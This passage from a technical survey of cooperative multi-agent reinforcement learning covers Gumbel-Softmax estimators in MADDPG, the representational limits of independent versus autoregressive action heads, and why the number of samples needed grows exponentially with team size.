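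The foraging result fits this explanation, since VDN and QMIX also learn from a replay buffer and trained for equally long. The warehouse result doesn't fit, because independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and COMA all scored between 0.30 and 1.16 there without using Gumbel-Softmax. Another explanation, from Papoudakis and colleagues, is that COMA, VDN, QMIX and MADDPG failed because large networks over joint observations and actions need more frequent rewards to learn from. Discrete actions alone can't explain the contrast with the particle tasks either, because cooperative navigation, one of those tasks, also has them.

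Wilkins (2021), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the suspicion by replacing MADDPG's actor update with a form of PPO, which needs no relaxation, while keeping a centralised critic for each agent. The new method did better than MADDPG on 8 × 8 foraging grids, scoring 1.00 on two tasks where MADDPG scored about 0.8. It did worse on every larger grid and in cooperative navigation, where it scored −220 to MADDPG's −142.

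Wilkins concludes that Gumbel-Softmax hurts MADDPG, but that the benefit of the deterministic policy it makes possible often outweighs the harm. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, because the new method also used recurrent networks and did not learn from a replay buffer. In addition, its actor trained on full discounted returns without subtracting a baseline, which tends to make policy gradients noisy.

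### Changing only the gradient estimator

Tilbury and colleagues designed a cleaner test. They kept MADDPG as it was and compared the original estimator, a straight-through Gumbel-Softmax with a temperature of 1, with four alternatives:

- **Lower temperature:** the same estimator with a tuned temperature below 1.
- **Annealed temperature:** a temperature that starts high and decays exponentially during training.
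- **Gumbel-Rao:** an average over several noise draws that all lead to the chosen action. At a given temperature, this has the same average gradient as the original but no more variance, and usually less.
- **Gapped straight-through:** fixed adjustments to the scores in place of the noise in the backward pass.

The gapped estimator first draws an action at random. It then raises that action's score to match the largest score and lowers the others where needed, so that each is at least 1 below it. If the agent draws the second action from scores of 2, 1 and 0, the scores become 1, 2 and 0, and the relaxed list at a temperature of 1 is (0.24, 0.67, 0.09). The list is the same every time the agent draws the second action from these scores, whereas the original estimator's list changes with every noise draw. This removes much of the randomness from the gradient.

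The tests covered seven foraging tasks and two warehouse tasks, with five training runs for each estimator. Tilbury and colleagues tuned each estimator's settings on one task per environment and reused them for the others. The following table compares the highest average returns with those in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark:

| Task | Best method, benchmark | MADDPG, benchmark | Original estimator, retested | Lower temperature | Gapped straight-through |
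|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8, 2 agents | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same with limited view | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10, 3 agents | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| The same with limited view | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15, 4 agents, 3 items | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
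| Foraging, 15 × 15, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Warehouse, 2 robots | 21.16 | 0.44 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 49.42 | 0.54 | 2.68 | 3.18 | 4.16 |

The gapped estimator did significantly better than the original on five tasks: the 10 × 10 grid with full view, all three 15 × 15 grids, and the warehouse with four robots. The warehouse gain, from 2.68 to 4.16, is the 55% improvement that Tilbury and colleagues highlight. Average return over all of training more than doubled there, from 0.84 to 1.82, so the team also learned faster. On the easier tasks, the choice of estimator made little difference.

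Tilbury and colleagues' experiment shows that the choice of estimator matters for MADDPG. They conclude that bias is a real problem, but it is less clear that bias explains the results. Lowering the temperature is the most direct test of bias, and it helped on some of the harder tasks. Gumbel-Rao, which by design reduces only the variance at a given temperature, did about as well as the lower temperature, with 0.43 on the hardest four-agent grid and 3.17 in the four-robot warehouse. The gapped estimator also came from an effort to reduce variance, so steadier gradients could explain part of its advantage.

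The table also suggests that the estimator was not the main cause of MADDPG's low benchmark scores. With the original estimator, MADDPG's score rose from 0.46 in the benchmark to 1.00 in Tilbury and colleagues' experiments on the smallest grid, and from 0.17 to 0.79 on one of the largest. Switching to the gapped estimator added nothing on the first grid and 0.04 on the second. Tilbury and colleagues trained for 5 to 7.5 million steps on the foraging tasks, compared with 2 million for MADDPG in the benchmark, and their agents did not share network weights. One or both of these differences probably matter more than the gradient estimator. In the four-robot warehouse, MADDPG with the best estimator reached less than a tenth of MAPPO's benchmark score, though MAPPO had trained for 40 million steps.

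Annealing the temperature did worse than the original estimator on most tasks. Tilbury and colleagues suggest that its effect on exploration or badly chosen starting and final temperatures may be the cause. Since the temperature doesn't directly affect hard choices, biased gradients during the early, high-temperature phase are a more likely cause than exploration.

On the hardest four-agent grid, Tilbury and colleagues also measured how much the gradients differed between the transitions in a batch. The differences grew faster with the gapped estimator, which they interpret as a sign of more informative gradients. In their later summary, they call this interpretation "merely a hunch" and say the reason for the improvement still needs investigation.

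The better estimators take longer to compute. For a head with five actions, one relaxation took 136 microseconds with the original estimator, 357 with the gapped one and between 439 and 502 with Gumbel-Rao, depending on the number of noise draws. With 1,000 actions, the gapped estimator was still about 2.5 times slower than the original, while Gumbel-Rao with 50 draws was 40 times slower.

### Summing over one agent's actions

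A head with only five actions may not need a relaxation. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) deals with a single agent that picks one of several distributions and then samples an action from it. Its main method sums over all the distributions instead of differentiating through the pick, and the paper treats straight-through Gumbel-Softmax as a biased alternative.

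The same idea works for one agent in a team. With the other agents' actions fixed, the critic can evaluate each of the agent's five actions, and the actor can maximise the average of these values, weighted by its action probabilities. The gradient depends on the values, so the critic's slopes between actions no longer matter. For ten agents, this requires the values of 41 joint actions per transition, the same ones that COMA compares. Summing over all the agents' choices at once would require 9,765,625 evaluations.

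Summing over all the actions takes more computation than a single pass with Gumbel-Softmax, and Jang and colleagues point out that it takes too much computation when there are many options. With five actions per agent, the extra computation is modest, especially if the critic returns the values of all of one agent's actions in a single pass, as COMA's does.

### A recent use

In *ICMAPE*, Hu, Russo and Pacchiano (2026) use Gumbel-Softmax to train teams that gather information. In one task, five agents repeatedly choose among three options, each of which can serve an unknown number of agents at once. If too many agents choose the same option, none of them gets anything from it. The team has to work out all three capacities with 90% accuracy in as few rounds as possible, and any agent can end the search by choosing a stop action.

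Each of the five agents has an actor with four outputs, one for each of the three options and one for stopping, so the team has 20 outputs in total. During training, the program applies a Gumbel-Softmax to each agent's output scores and passes the resulting relaxed actions to centralised critics. After training, each agent scores its actions using only its own history and takes the highest-scoring one, without added noise.

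For comparison, Hu and colleagues also trained central controllers that choose among 3⁵ = 243 joint assignments and one shared stop action. Five agents with four actions each would otherwise have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions, but 781 of these include at least one agent that stops, and all 781 have the same effect.

Their critic, like COMA's, has a separate output for each of one agent's actions. If a relaxed action is used to take a weighted average of these outputs, the estimate changes linearly between any two of that agent's actions, so the slopes give the correct difference in value. The bias described earlier can then arise only where an agent's action is an input to its teammates' critics.

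The trained team identified the capacities with 91% accuracy after 13.5 rounds on average. VDN, which needs no relaxation, also reached the target accuracy but did not learn to stop as early. In a harder version with three agents and five options, only the method with Gumbel-Softmax reliably reached the target. Each method had three training runs, and the two methods differ in much more than the relaxation. Still, the results show that a team can learn to coordinate well with Gumbel-Softmax despite its bias.

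## What independent heads cannot represent, and what they fail to learn

A network with independent heads is small because no head depends on what the other heads choose. But this independence also means that the network can't represent some stochastic policies, and may never learn some good policies that it can represent.

### Choices that depend on each other

Suppose two agents should both go left half the time and both go right the other half. A joint output layer can give each of these joint actions a probability of 0.5. With independent heads, each agent has to go left with probability 0.5, so all four joint actions have a probability of 0.25 and the agents go in different directions half the time. If each agent goes left with probability 0.9 instead, they go in different directions only 18% of the time, but they both go right only 1% of the time.

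*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2000) uses a meal to illustrate the problem. One part of the controller picks the drink and another picks the food. The ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If the two parts choose independently in these proportions, they serve vodka with cereal 9% of the time and milk with pickles another 9%. This "factored" controller can therefore represent only some of the policies available to a joint controller, which assigns a probability to every combination.

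The heads are independent only for a given input. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a policy whose joint probability is a product over agents, with each factor depending on all the agents' observations. If a landmark is on the left in half of all states, both heads can choose left in those states and right in the others, and the agents will always match. The problem arises only when the agents must coordinate a random choice in the same state.

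Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, measure how much a product of separate probabilities leaves out. Let P be the distribution over joint actions that the controller should reproduce for a given input. The total correlation is

TC = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / (P(a₁) × … × P(aₙ))],

where the sum runs over all joint actions. In the left-right example, the two correct joint actions have a probability of 1/2 under P and 1/4 under the product, so the total correlation is 2 × 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For the meal, it is about 0.47 bits. It is zero only if the agents' choices are already independent.

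Vyaltsev and colleagues prove that, however large the network is, independent heads can't get closer to P than the total correlation, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The smallest possible error is larger when agents observe different things, because each lacks information that the others have. A central controller gives every head the same input, so its smallest possible error is exactly the total correlation, averaged over inputs.

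The error can grow with team size. If ten agents should all go left or all go right, with equal probability, the total correlation between their actions is nine bits. Independent heads that each choose left half the time produce a correct joint action only once in 512 draws on average.

### When a fixed joint action is enough

A team with full observation and a shared reward does not need random choices. The expected value of a random policy in a state is a weighted average of the Q-values of its joint actions, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The controller can always take the joint action with the largest Q-value, and independent heads can represent this by giving each agent's part of that action a probability of 1. In the left-right example, if the two directions earn the same reward, the agents can always go left.

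Peshkin and colleagues make the same point about fully observed games. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, extend it to rewards that depend on everything the team has done. In their main example, drones monitor roads, and checking a road is worth less if another drone has just checked it. Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove that even with such rewards, choosing actions independently does not lower the best achievable reward, provided that every agent's policy can use the full history of all the agents.

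This argument also limits how widely an example from Gupta and colleagues applies. In their example, exactly two of five drones must climb to a higher altitude, and they calculate that independent policies succeed at most 34.56% of the time. That figure assumes that every drone climbs with the same probability, as happens when identical drones share one policy and can't tell themselves apart. The best such probability is 0.4. A controller with a separate head for each drone can send drones 1 and 2 up every time and always succeed.

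Coordinated randomness does matter against an opponent. Suppose an attacker chooses one of two doors, and two guards stop the attack only if both are at that door. The attacker knows the guards' policy but not the outcome of their random choices. If the guards always go to the same door, the attacker takes the other one. If they choose independently, the best they can do is each pick a door at random, which stops a quarter of attacks. They can stop half if they pick one door at random and both go there.

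It can also help a controller that has no memory. Suppose that two agents must carry a box through one of two doors. One door is locked, but the agents can't see which, and a failed attempt leaves their observations unchanged. A memoryless controller that always chooses the same door will be stuck forever half the time. Random choices take four attempts on average if the agents choose independently, and two if they coordinate. A controller with memory needs no randomness, because it can try one door and then the other, which takes 1.5 attempts on average.

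The third case is imitation of an expert who solves the same problem in different ways. Vyaltsev and colleagues test this in a narrow corridor where two agents have to swap ends, and one must step into a side cell to let the other pass. The training data contain two solutions, with a different agent giving way in each. In the state where the solutions diverge, one agent should wait while the other moves.

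Three existing methods let agents exchange messages but then sample each agent's action separately. After training, only about 50% of the joint actions they sampled were valid. In the rest, both agents waited or both moved and collided. Each agent had learned to wait about half the time, as in the data, so better training on the same data would not have helped. Training on reward could have avoided the problem, because the agents would have been rewarded for settling on one of the two solutions.

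A shared random bit in the input would remove the limit for two equally likely solutions, because every head could choose the first solution when the bit is 0 and the second when it is 1. But ordinary imitation does not train the heads to use the bit, because a bit drawn at random during training is unrelated to which solution the expert used in that example.

### The Climb game

Independent heads can also fail to learn a policy that they can represent easily. The standard example is the Climb game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. The six-agent game described earlier is a milder relative of it. In the original, two agents choose among three actions and receive these payoffs:

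| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1: action 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (1, 1), which earns 11. Each head only has to give its first action a probability of 1.

At the start of training, however, an agent's partner acts more or less at random. Against a partner that chooses uniformly, the average payoffs are:

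| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2 | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents prefer their third action, so the team moves to (3, 3) and earns 5. If the agents then take turns to choose the best reply to each other, they make two more changes:

1. Agent 1 switches to action 2, which raises the payoff from 5 to 6.
2. Agent 2 switches to action 2, which raises the payoff from 6 to 7.

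At (2, 2), neither agent can do better alone. If either switches to action 1, the payoff drops from 7 to −30. If either switches to action 3, it drops to 0 or 6, depending on which agent switches. The agents have to switch to action 1 together to reach 11.

Small simultaneous changes don't help either. Suppose that both heads move a probability of ε from action 2 to action 1. The expected payoff becomes

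7 − 74ε + 78ε².

As ε increases, the expected payoff first falls, reaching a low of about −10.6 when ε is 0.47, and exceeds 7 only when each agent chooses action 1 more than about 95% of the time. A joint output layer can move probability ε directly from (2, 2) to (1, 1), which raises the expected payoff to 7 + 4ε.

A joint action is a strict Nash equilibrium if any change by a single agent makes the outcome worse. In the Climb game, (1, 1) and (2, 2) both meet this condition. Peshkin and colleagues prove that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient training of a factored controller. Centralising training doesn't remove these local optima because, as described earlier, the agents' separate updates already add up to a step on the joint objective.

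The earlier game with payoffs of 1 and 0.5 also had a local optimum, but an actor that started with equal probabilities still found the better answer. In the Climb game, starting with equal probabilities leads the actor away from the best answer. Gupta and colleagues use the term relative overgeneralisation for when agents settle on actions that are only locally optimal. Bhustali and colleagues list a related problem called shadowed equilibria, in which penalties around a good joint action hide it from agents that learn separately.

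A similar trap can arise over two time steps. In an example that Peshkin and colleagues take from Boutilier, agent 1 first chooses between a safe reward of 5 and a matching game, in which the team gets 10 if the agents' actions match and loses 10 if they differ. If agent 2 chooses each action between 25% and 75% of the time, the safe option is at least as good for agent 1. But once agent 1 always takes the safe option, agent 2's choice no longer affects the reward, so nothing trains agent 2 to become more predictable. The team can stay at a reward of 5, although independent heads can represent a policy that earns 10.

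### Autoregressive heads

Both problems become easier if each head can use the choices already made. Autoregressive heads choose the agents' actions one at a time, and the probability of a joint action follows from the chain rule:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

In the left-right example, the first head chooses left or right with equal probability, and the second copies its choice. The agents always match, and each direction still occurs half the time. The logarithm of the joint probability is still a sum with one term per agent, so policy gradient methods work as before.

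The output layer also stays small, with m units for each of n agents. A simple design runs the same network once per agent, reusing the same m output units each time. For ten agents with five actions each, the input consists of 400 numbers for the joined observations, 50 for the actions already chosen and 10 to indicate whose turn it is. With two hidden layers of 200 units and five output units, the network has 133,000 weights, compared with 130,000 for the earlier actor with ten independent heads.

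In principle, autoregressive heads can represent any joint distribution, but a network of this size can't represent all of them. The tenth head alone may receive any of 1,953,125 combinations of earlier actions. A table with separate probabilities for every combination at every head would need 9,765,624 free numbers, as many as a table of the joint distribution. The network needs fewer weights because it treats similar combinations alike, so it works well only if the agents' choices depend on one another in a fairly regular way.

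In the Climb game, autoregressive heads can reach the payoff of 11 more easily because agent 2 can learn to answer action 1 with action 1 and action 2 with action 2. Once agent 2 has learned the best reply to each action, agent 1's three actions are worth 11, 7 and 5, so agent 1 has a clear reason to choose the first.

Autoregressive heads can still get stuck if agent 1 stops trying action 1 too soon. Suppose agent 2 responds to action 1 sometimes with action 1 and otherwise with action 2. Agent 1 then prefers action 1 to a guaranteed payoff of 7 only if agent 2 responds with action 1 more than 90% of the time. Agent 2 can practise that response only when agent 1 chooses action 1, which at first looks like a bad choice. Autoregressive heads remove the need for both agents to change at once, but they still depend on exploration.

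The main drawback is time. With ten agents, the controller needs ten sequential steps to choose each joint action, because the tenth agent's action can't be computed before the other nine. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) adds that agents with such policies can't act separately, since each needs the actions of those before it. This doesn't matter for a central controller, which chooses all the actions.

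Taking the most probable action from each head in turn also doesn't always give the most probable joint action. For example, agent 1 might choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If agent 2 responds to A with one of two equally likely actions, each of those joint actions has a probability of 0.3. If agent 2 always responds to B with the same action, that joint action has a probability of 0.4. A controller that takes the most probable action at each step starts with A, so it selects a joint action with a probability of only 0.3.

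### The Multi-Agent Transformer

The best-known design with autoregressive heads is the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and uses attention to combine information from different positions. MAT treats the team as a sequence of agents. An encoder combines all the agents' observations, and a decoder then chooses the actions one by one, taking the actions already chosen as input.

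During training, the decoder can compute all the probabilities in a single pass instead of a slow sequence of steps, because the stored data already contain every agent's action. A mask prevents each agent's output from depending on its own action or those of later agents.

Wen and colleagues justify the design by decomposing the advantage of a joint action over the current policy into a sum with one term per agent. Each term measures how much that agent's choice changes the expected payoff, given the choices before it. In the Climb game, a uniformly random team earns −3.44 on average. If agent 1 chooses action 1, the expected payoff falls to −6.33, a change of −2.89. If agent 2 then also chooses action 1, it rises to 11, a change of 17.33. The two changes add up to the joint action's advantage of 14.44.

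Wen and colleagues point out that if each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action must have one too. But this agent-by-agent search may miss the best joint action. In the Climb game with a uniformly random team, only action 3 has a positive advantage for agent 1, and once agent 1 has chosen it, only action 3 has a positive advantage for agent 2. The search therefore reaches a payoff of 5 instead of the best payoff, 11.

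Wen and colleagues also state that MAT's training improves the team's performance at every update, but Amato notes that this guarantee is not proven. He adds that MAT has no memory of earlier observations and needs central control after training, although other authors often describe it as a method for decentralised execution.

In 15 StarCraft battles, Wen and colleagues compared MAT with MAPPO and with MAT-Dec, a version that keeps the encoder as a critic but gives each agent an independent policy. The table shows the win rates in five of the harder battles:

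| Battle | Agents | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 90.6% | 83.1% | 88.2% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 6 | 98.8% | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 8 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| 25 marines against 25 | 25 | 100% | 86.9% | 100% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 27 | 100% | 95.3% | 93.1% |

MAT beat MAT-Dec in 10 of the 15 battles and tied in the other 5. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoder is important. But each MAT-Dec agent also chooses from its own observation alone, while MAT uses every agent's. The gain could therefore come from the extra information, the autoregressive choices, or both. A fairer test would give the independent heads all the observations too.

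### Larger teams

Attention compares every agent with every other, so its memory use grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces attention with retention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each step, retention multiplies the summary by a number between 0 and 1, then adds the new information. The summary can carry over from one time step to the next, so Sable also retains information from earlier observations.

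Sable had the best results on 34 of 45 tasks, and MAT on three. In a version of cooperative navigation with continuous forces, Sable scored −38.8 with ten agents, compared with −42.3 for the next-best method. With 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT.

The largest test had 1,024 agents. MAT needed more than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory, while Sable trained stably, and about 40–50% of its agents reached their target positions. This shows that autoregressive heads can run at that scale, but it is weak evidence of whether coordinated choices help. The team's reward depends on the sum of each agent's distance from its own target, so independent heads could represent an optimal policy. Sable's memory of earlier timesteps may also explain part of its lead over MAT on other tasks.

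Other work keeps the autoregressive heads and changes the rest of the design:

- *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces attention with Mamba, another mechanism whose cost grows linearly with the number of agents, and matches MAT's performance.
- Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025), in *Oryx*, adapt Sable to learn from a fixed dataset instead of from its own trials.
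- *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several versions of Sable on data from many tasks at once.
- *AOAD-MAT* (2025) also predicts which agent should choose next. The chain rule holds for any order, but some orders may be easier to learn. For example, it may help if the agent with the fewest good options chooses first.

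### Refining a joint action over several rounds

A controller can also coordinate the agents by proposing actions for all of them at once and then revising the proposal in rounds. Each round takes one step, and the number of rounds can stay the same as the team grows.

Vyaltsev and colleagues use this approach in Decentralized Master-Mind (DMM), a method for moving many agents to their goals without collisions. At each time step, the agents do the following:

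1. Each agent starts with random preferences over its five actions, which Vyaltsev and colleagues call an intent.
2. It sends its intent and a learned message to nearby agents.
3. The network uses the incoming messages to compute the agent's action probabilities, and the agent samples one action as a vote.
4. The agent shifts its intent part of the way towards that vote.
5. After several rounds of the previous three steps, each agent takes the action that its intent favours most.

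Votes within a round are independent, but each depends on the neighbours' random choices in earlier rounds. If one agent happens to lean towards waiting, the other can lean towards moving, and later rounds strengthen the agreement.

In the corridor test, 94.8% of DMM's joint actions were valid with four rounds, 99.6% with eight and 99.9% with twelve. DMM produced the two solutions about equally often, so it had not learned only one of them.

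This result depended on two kinds of help during training. At each round, the program replaced the agent's vote with the expert's action 80% of the time, and it often biased the starting intent towards that action too. When Vyaltsev and colleagues phased out both during training, only about 50% of joint actions were valid, no better than with independent sampling. The network probably learned to ignore the intents because, without information about the expert's choice, they didn't help to predict it. A shared random bit is useless in ordinary imitation for the same reason.

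In larger tests without outside correction of the actions, DMM generally reached the goals more often than LC-MAPF, which uses the same basic network and training data but samples each agent's action only once, though the differences were small in some settings. After further training on reward, DMM succeeded in every test with 192 agents in a warehouse and in 92.2% of tests with 256 agents on city maps. LC-MAPF, without that further training, succeeded in 93.8% and 80.5%, respectively.

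DMM also brought all 1,048,576 agents to their goals in each of four large mazes, taking about 4.3 hours on average on four graphics processors. A separate program changed any proposed moves that would have caused a collision. The same kind of program without DMM's proposals left about 11% of the agents short of their goals when time ran out, so the learned policy made a clear difference. But the correction program uses every agent's position, which makes the full system centralised, and the result doesn't show that refinement alone can prevent collisions among a million agents.

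Refinement may help even when the best joint action is not random. *REFINEPPO* (2026) considers a single agent whose action has two parts, where the best second part depends on the first. A network that outputs both at once has to compute the first part internally and then use it to compute the second. A network with two rounds can output the first part in one round and take it as an input in the next. Both networks can represent the same policy, but the one with two rounds may need less data to learn it.

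Agents that revise their actions alone may still fail to coordinate after several rounds. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) considers agents that improve their actions using only their own Q-functions. The individual-global-max condition applies only to each agent's best action, so it doesn't ensure that partly improved actions work well together. DMM's agents exchange their intents between rounds, and a central controller could do the same by feeding all n proposed actions back into the network. For ten agents with five actions each, that would add 50 inputs and leave the output layer at 50 units.

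## What stays exponential in the critic and in the number of samples

The critic described earlier for ten agents with five actions each has one output and 130,200 weights. But in every state it must be able to give a value to any of the 9,765,625 joint actions, and its training data will cover only a small fraction of them.

### A small network for a large table

Suppose every joint action in one state earns either 0 or 1, with no pattern. A table of these rewards takes one bit per joint action, or about 9.8 million bits. The critic's weights, at 32 bits each, hold only about 4.2 million bits, so it can't represent most such tables even for a single state. A larger critic could store the table, but it would have to train on every entry, because the rewards of some joint actions would give no information about the rest.

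A critic therefore works only where values generalise from one joint action to another, as they often do in cooperative navigation. If moving agent 3 towards an uncovered landmark helps when agent 7 goes left, it probably also helps when agent 7 goes right, so one transition improves the critic's estimates for many joint actions.

Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021) argue in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* that learning an accurate joint value function takes exponentially more samples as the team grows, which makes centralised critics impractical for large teams. The exponential growth holds for an unstructured table of values, but not in general. If the Q-function is a sum of per-agent terms, the values of the 41 joint actions that COMA compares determine all 9,765,625 values in a state.

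### One good joint action among mⁿ

Without structure, the number of trials grows exponentially whatever network the learner uses. Suppose one joint action, chosen at random from the N = mⁿ possibilities, earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. The learner tries joint actions until it earns the reward.

1. Until then, every trial returns 0, so the learner finds out only that the joint actions it has tried are wrong. All the untried ones remain equally likely.
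2. Repeating a joint action wastes a trial, so the best any learner can do is to try a new one each time.
3. Whatever order it uses, the rewarding joint action is equally likely to be in any position. The average number of trials is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

For ten agents with five actions each, this is 4,882,813 trials, and for twenty agents it is about 4.8 × 10¹³. A learner that picks joint actions uniformly at random, with repeats, needs twice as many on average.

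The proof makes no assumption about the output layer, so it applies equally to a DQN, independent heads and autoregressive heads. It also doesn't depend on what the networks can represent. A single hidden unit can compute the right values by adding the ten inputs for the correct actions, subtracting 9 and setting negative totals to 0, as many networks do. The result is 1 for the rewarding joint action and 0 for every other. But until the team finds the reward, the critic trains only on zeros, so its gradients can't guide the actor towards the rewarding action. The next section describes a 2025 experiment on a task of this kind.

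Noisy rewards make the search harder, because one trial is no longer enough to tell whether a joint action is good. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that assigns tasks to language-model agents with hidden preferences. For a noisy version of the problem above, it shows that any algorithm's total loss over K episodes, compared with always using the best assignment, is at least of order √(mⁿK). The average loss per episode is therefore at least of order √(mⁿ/K), which becomes small only when K is much larger than mⁿ.

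### Structure that shortens the search

Most real tasks reward partial success. If the team earned 0.1 for each agent that chose its correct action, 41 trials would be enough to find the best joint action. If only one joint action earns a reward, a team with nine correct agents out of ten earns the same as a team with none.

Garrido-Merchán lists how much various kinds of structure reduce the size of the representation. With five actions per agent, if each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of two neighbours, each agent needs a table of 5³ = 125 entries, and a team of ten needs 1,250. If only the number of agents choosing each action matters, ten agents have 1,001 combinations of counts. Garrido-Merchán describes the size of this second representation as linear in the number of agents, n, but that is true only with two actions. With five, it grows as n⁴.

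Shi and colleagues' main result also relies on structure. Their controller is given the possible preferences and how an agent with each one would behave. If each agent's response depends only on its own preference, and two further conditions hold, the controller can keep a separate estimate for each agent, and its loss bound has no exponential factor. With ten agents and four possible preferences each, it stores 40 probabilities instead of 1,048,576. If only the condition on responses is dropped, the exponential factor returns.

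Diminishing returns, as in Zolfimoselo and colleagues' road-monitoring task, also help. Optimising one agent's policy at a time, with earlier agents' policies fixed, then guarantees a fraction of the best value, at most one half. For a fixed total error, the number of sampled trajectories in their bound grows roughly as n² log n. The single-reward problem has the opposite structure, because only the tenth correct choice adds any reward.

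A designer can also guide exploration by rewarding agents for attending to the same parts of the environment, as Lee and colleagues do. Two agents that must step on a moving stag at the same moment are more likely to succeed if both are attending to it. This reward can help when good joint actions involve a shared object, but not when the good joint action is placed at random.

### How often a sampled gradient points the right way

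Lowe and colleagues use a similar game to explain why policy gradients struggle with large teams. Each of n agents chooses 0 or 1, and agent i chooses 1 with probability θᵢ, which starts at 0.5. The team gets a reward of 1 if every agent chooses 1, and 0 otherwise.

A policy gradient without a baseline multiplies the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action. With respect to θᵢ, that derivative is 1/θᵢ = 2 if agent i chose 1, and −1/(1 − θᵢ) = −2 if it chose 0. A single sample therefore has two possible results:

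- If all agents choose 1, which happens with probability 0.5ⁿ, the gradient estimate is 2 for every agent.
- Otherwise the reward is 0, so the estimate is 0 for every agent.

The average estimate, 2 × 0.5ⁿ = 0.5ⁿ⁻¹, equals the true gradient, because the expected reward is θ₁ × … × θₙ and its derivative with respect to θᵢ is the product of the other n − 1 probabilities. (Lowe and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the probability.) With ten agents, one sample in 1,024 moves the policy in the right direction, and the rest leave it unchanged. A batch of 1,024 samples contains at least one success 63% of the time with ten agents, but only 0.1% with twenty.

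Lowe and colleagues state this result for a different reward, which the team earns whenever all agents choose the same action, and switch to the all-1 reward partway through the proof. The result is false for the reward in their statement. The expected reward would be

θ₁ × … × θₙ + (1 − θ₁) × … × (1 − θₙ),

and the derivatives of the two terms cancel when every θᵢ is 0.5. The true gradient is then zero, so no direction counts as correct. A sample can still be useful. If all agents happen to agree, the update moves each of them towards the action they chose, which raises the expected reward.

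### What a baseline or a critic changes

The following table shows how often a small step along an estimate from one sample would raise the expected reward in the all-1 game with ten agents. All four estimates have the same average, 1/512 per agent.

| What multiplies the log-probability derivative | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |
| The reward minus its average, 1/1,024 | 37.8% | 37.6% | 24.6% |
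| COMA's advantage, from an exact centralised critic | 1.1% | 0% | 98.9% |
| An exact critic for each agent's own action | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% |

Subtracting the average reward makes right steps far more common, but hardly improves learning. After a failure, each agent moves very slightly away from the action it chose, a step that is wrong about as often as it is right. The variance of the estimate falls by only 0.1%. Before the first success, the learner would estimate the average reward as 0, so subtracting it would change nothing.

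COMA's advantage is non-zero when all n agents choose 1 or exactly one of them doesn't. These useful samples have probability (n + 1) × 0.5ⁿ. With 10 agents, that is 11 times the probability that all of them choose 1, but the probability of a useful sample still shrinks exponentially as agents are added.

The last row looks best because an exact critic for one agent has already averaged over its teammates' possible actions. It gives action 1 a value of 1/512 and action 0 a value of 0. Learning those values takes many trials, which the table doesn't count, because the team succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts.

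With exact critics, a centralised critic increases the variance of the gradient compared with a separate critic for each agent, although Lowe and colleagues suggest that it reduces the variance because its inputs include the other agents' actions. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove that the additional variance grows at most linearly with the number of agents. With COMA's baseline, their bound on the additional variance no longer depends on the number of agents.

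The number of samples needed can grow exponentially even when the variance has a linear bound. In the all-1 game, the variance shrinks as the team grows, but the squared gradient shrinks faster. The number of samples needed to detect the gradient depends on the ratio of the variance to the squared gradient, which is about 2ⁿ.

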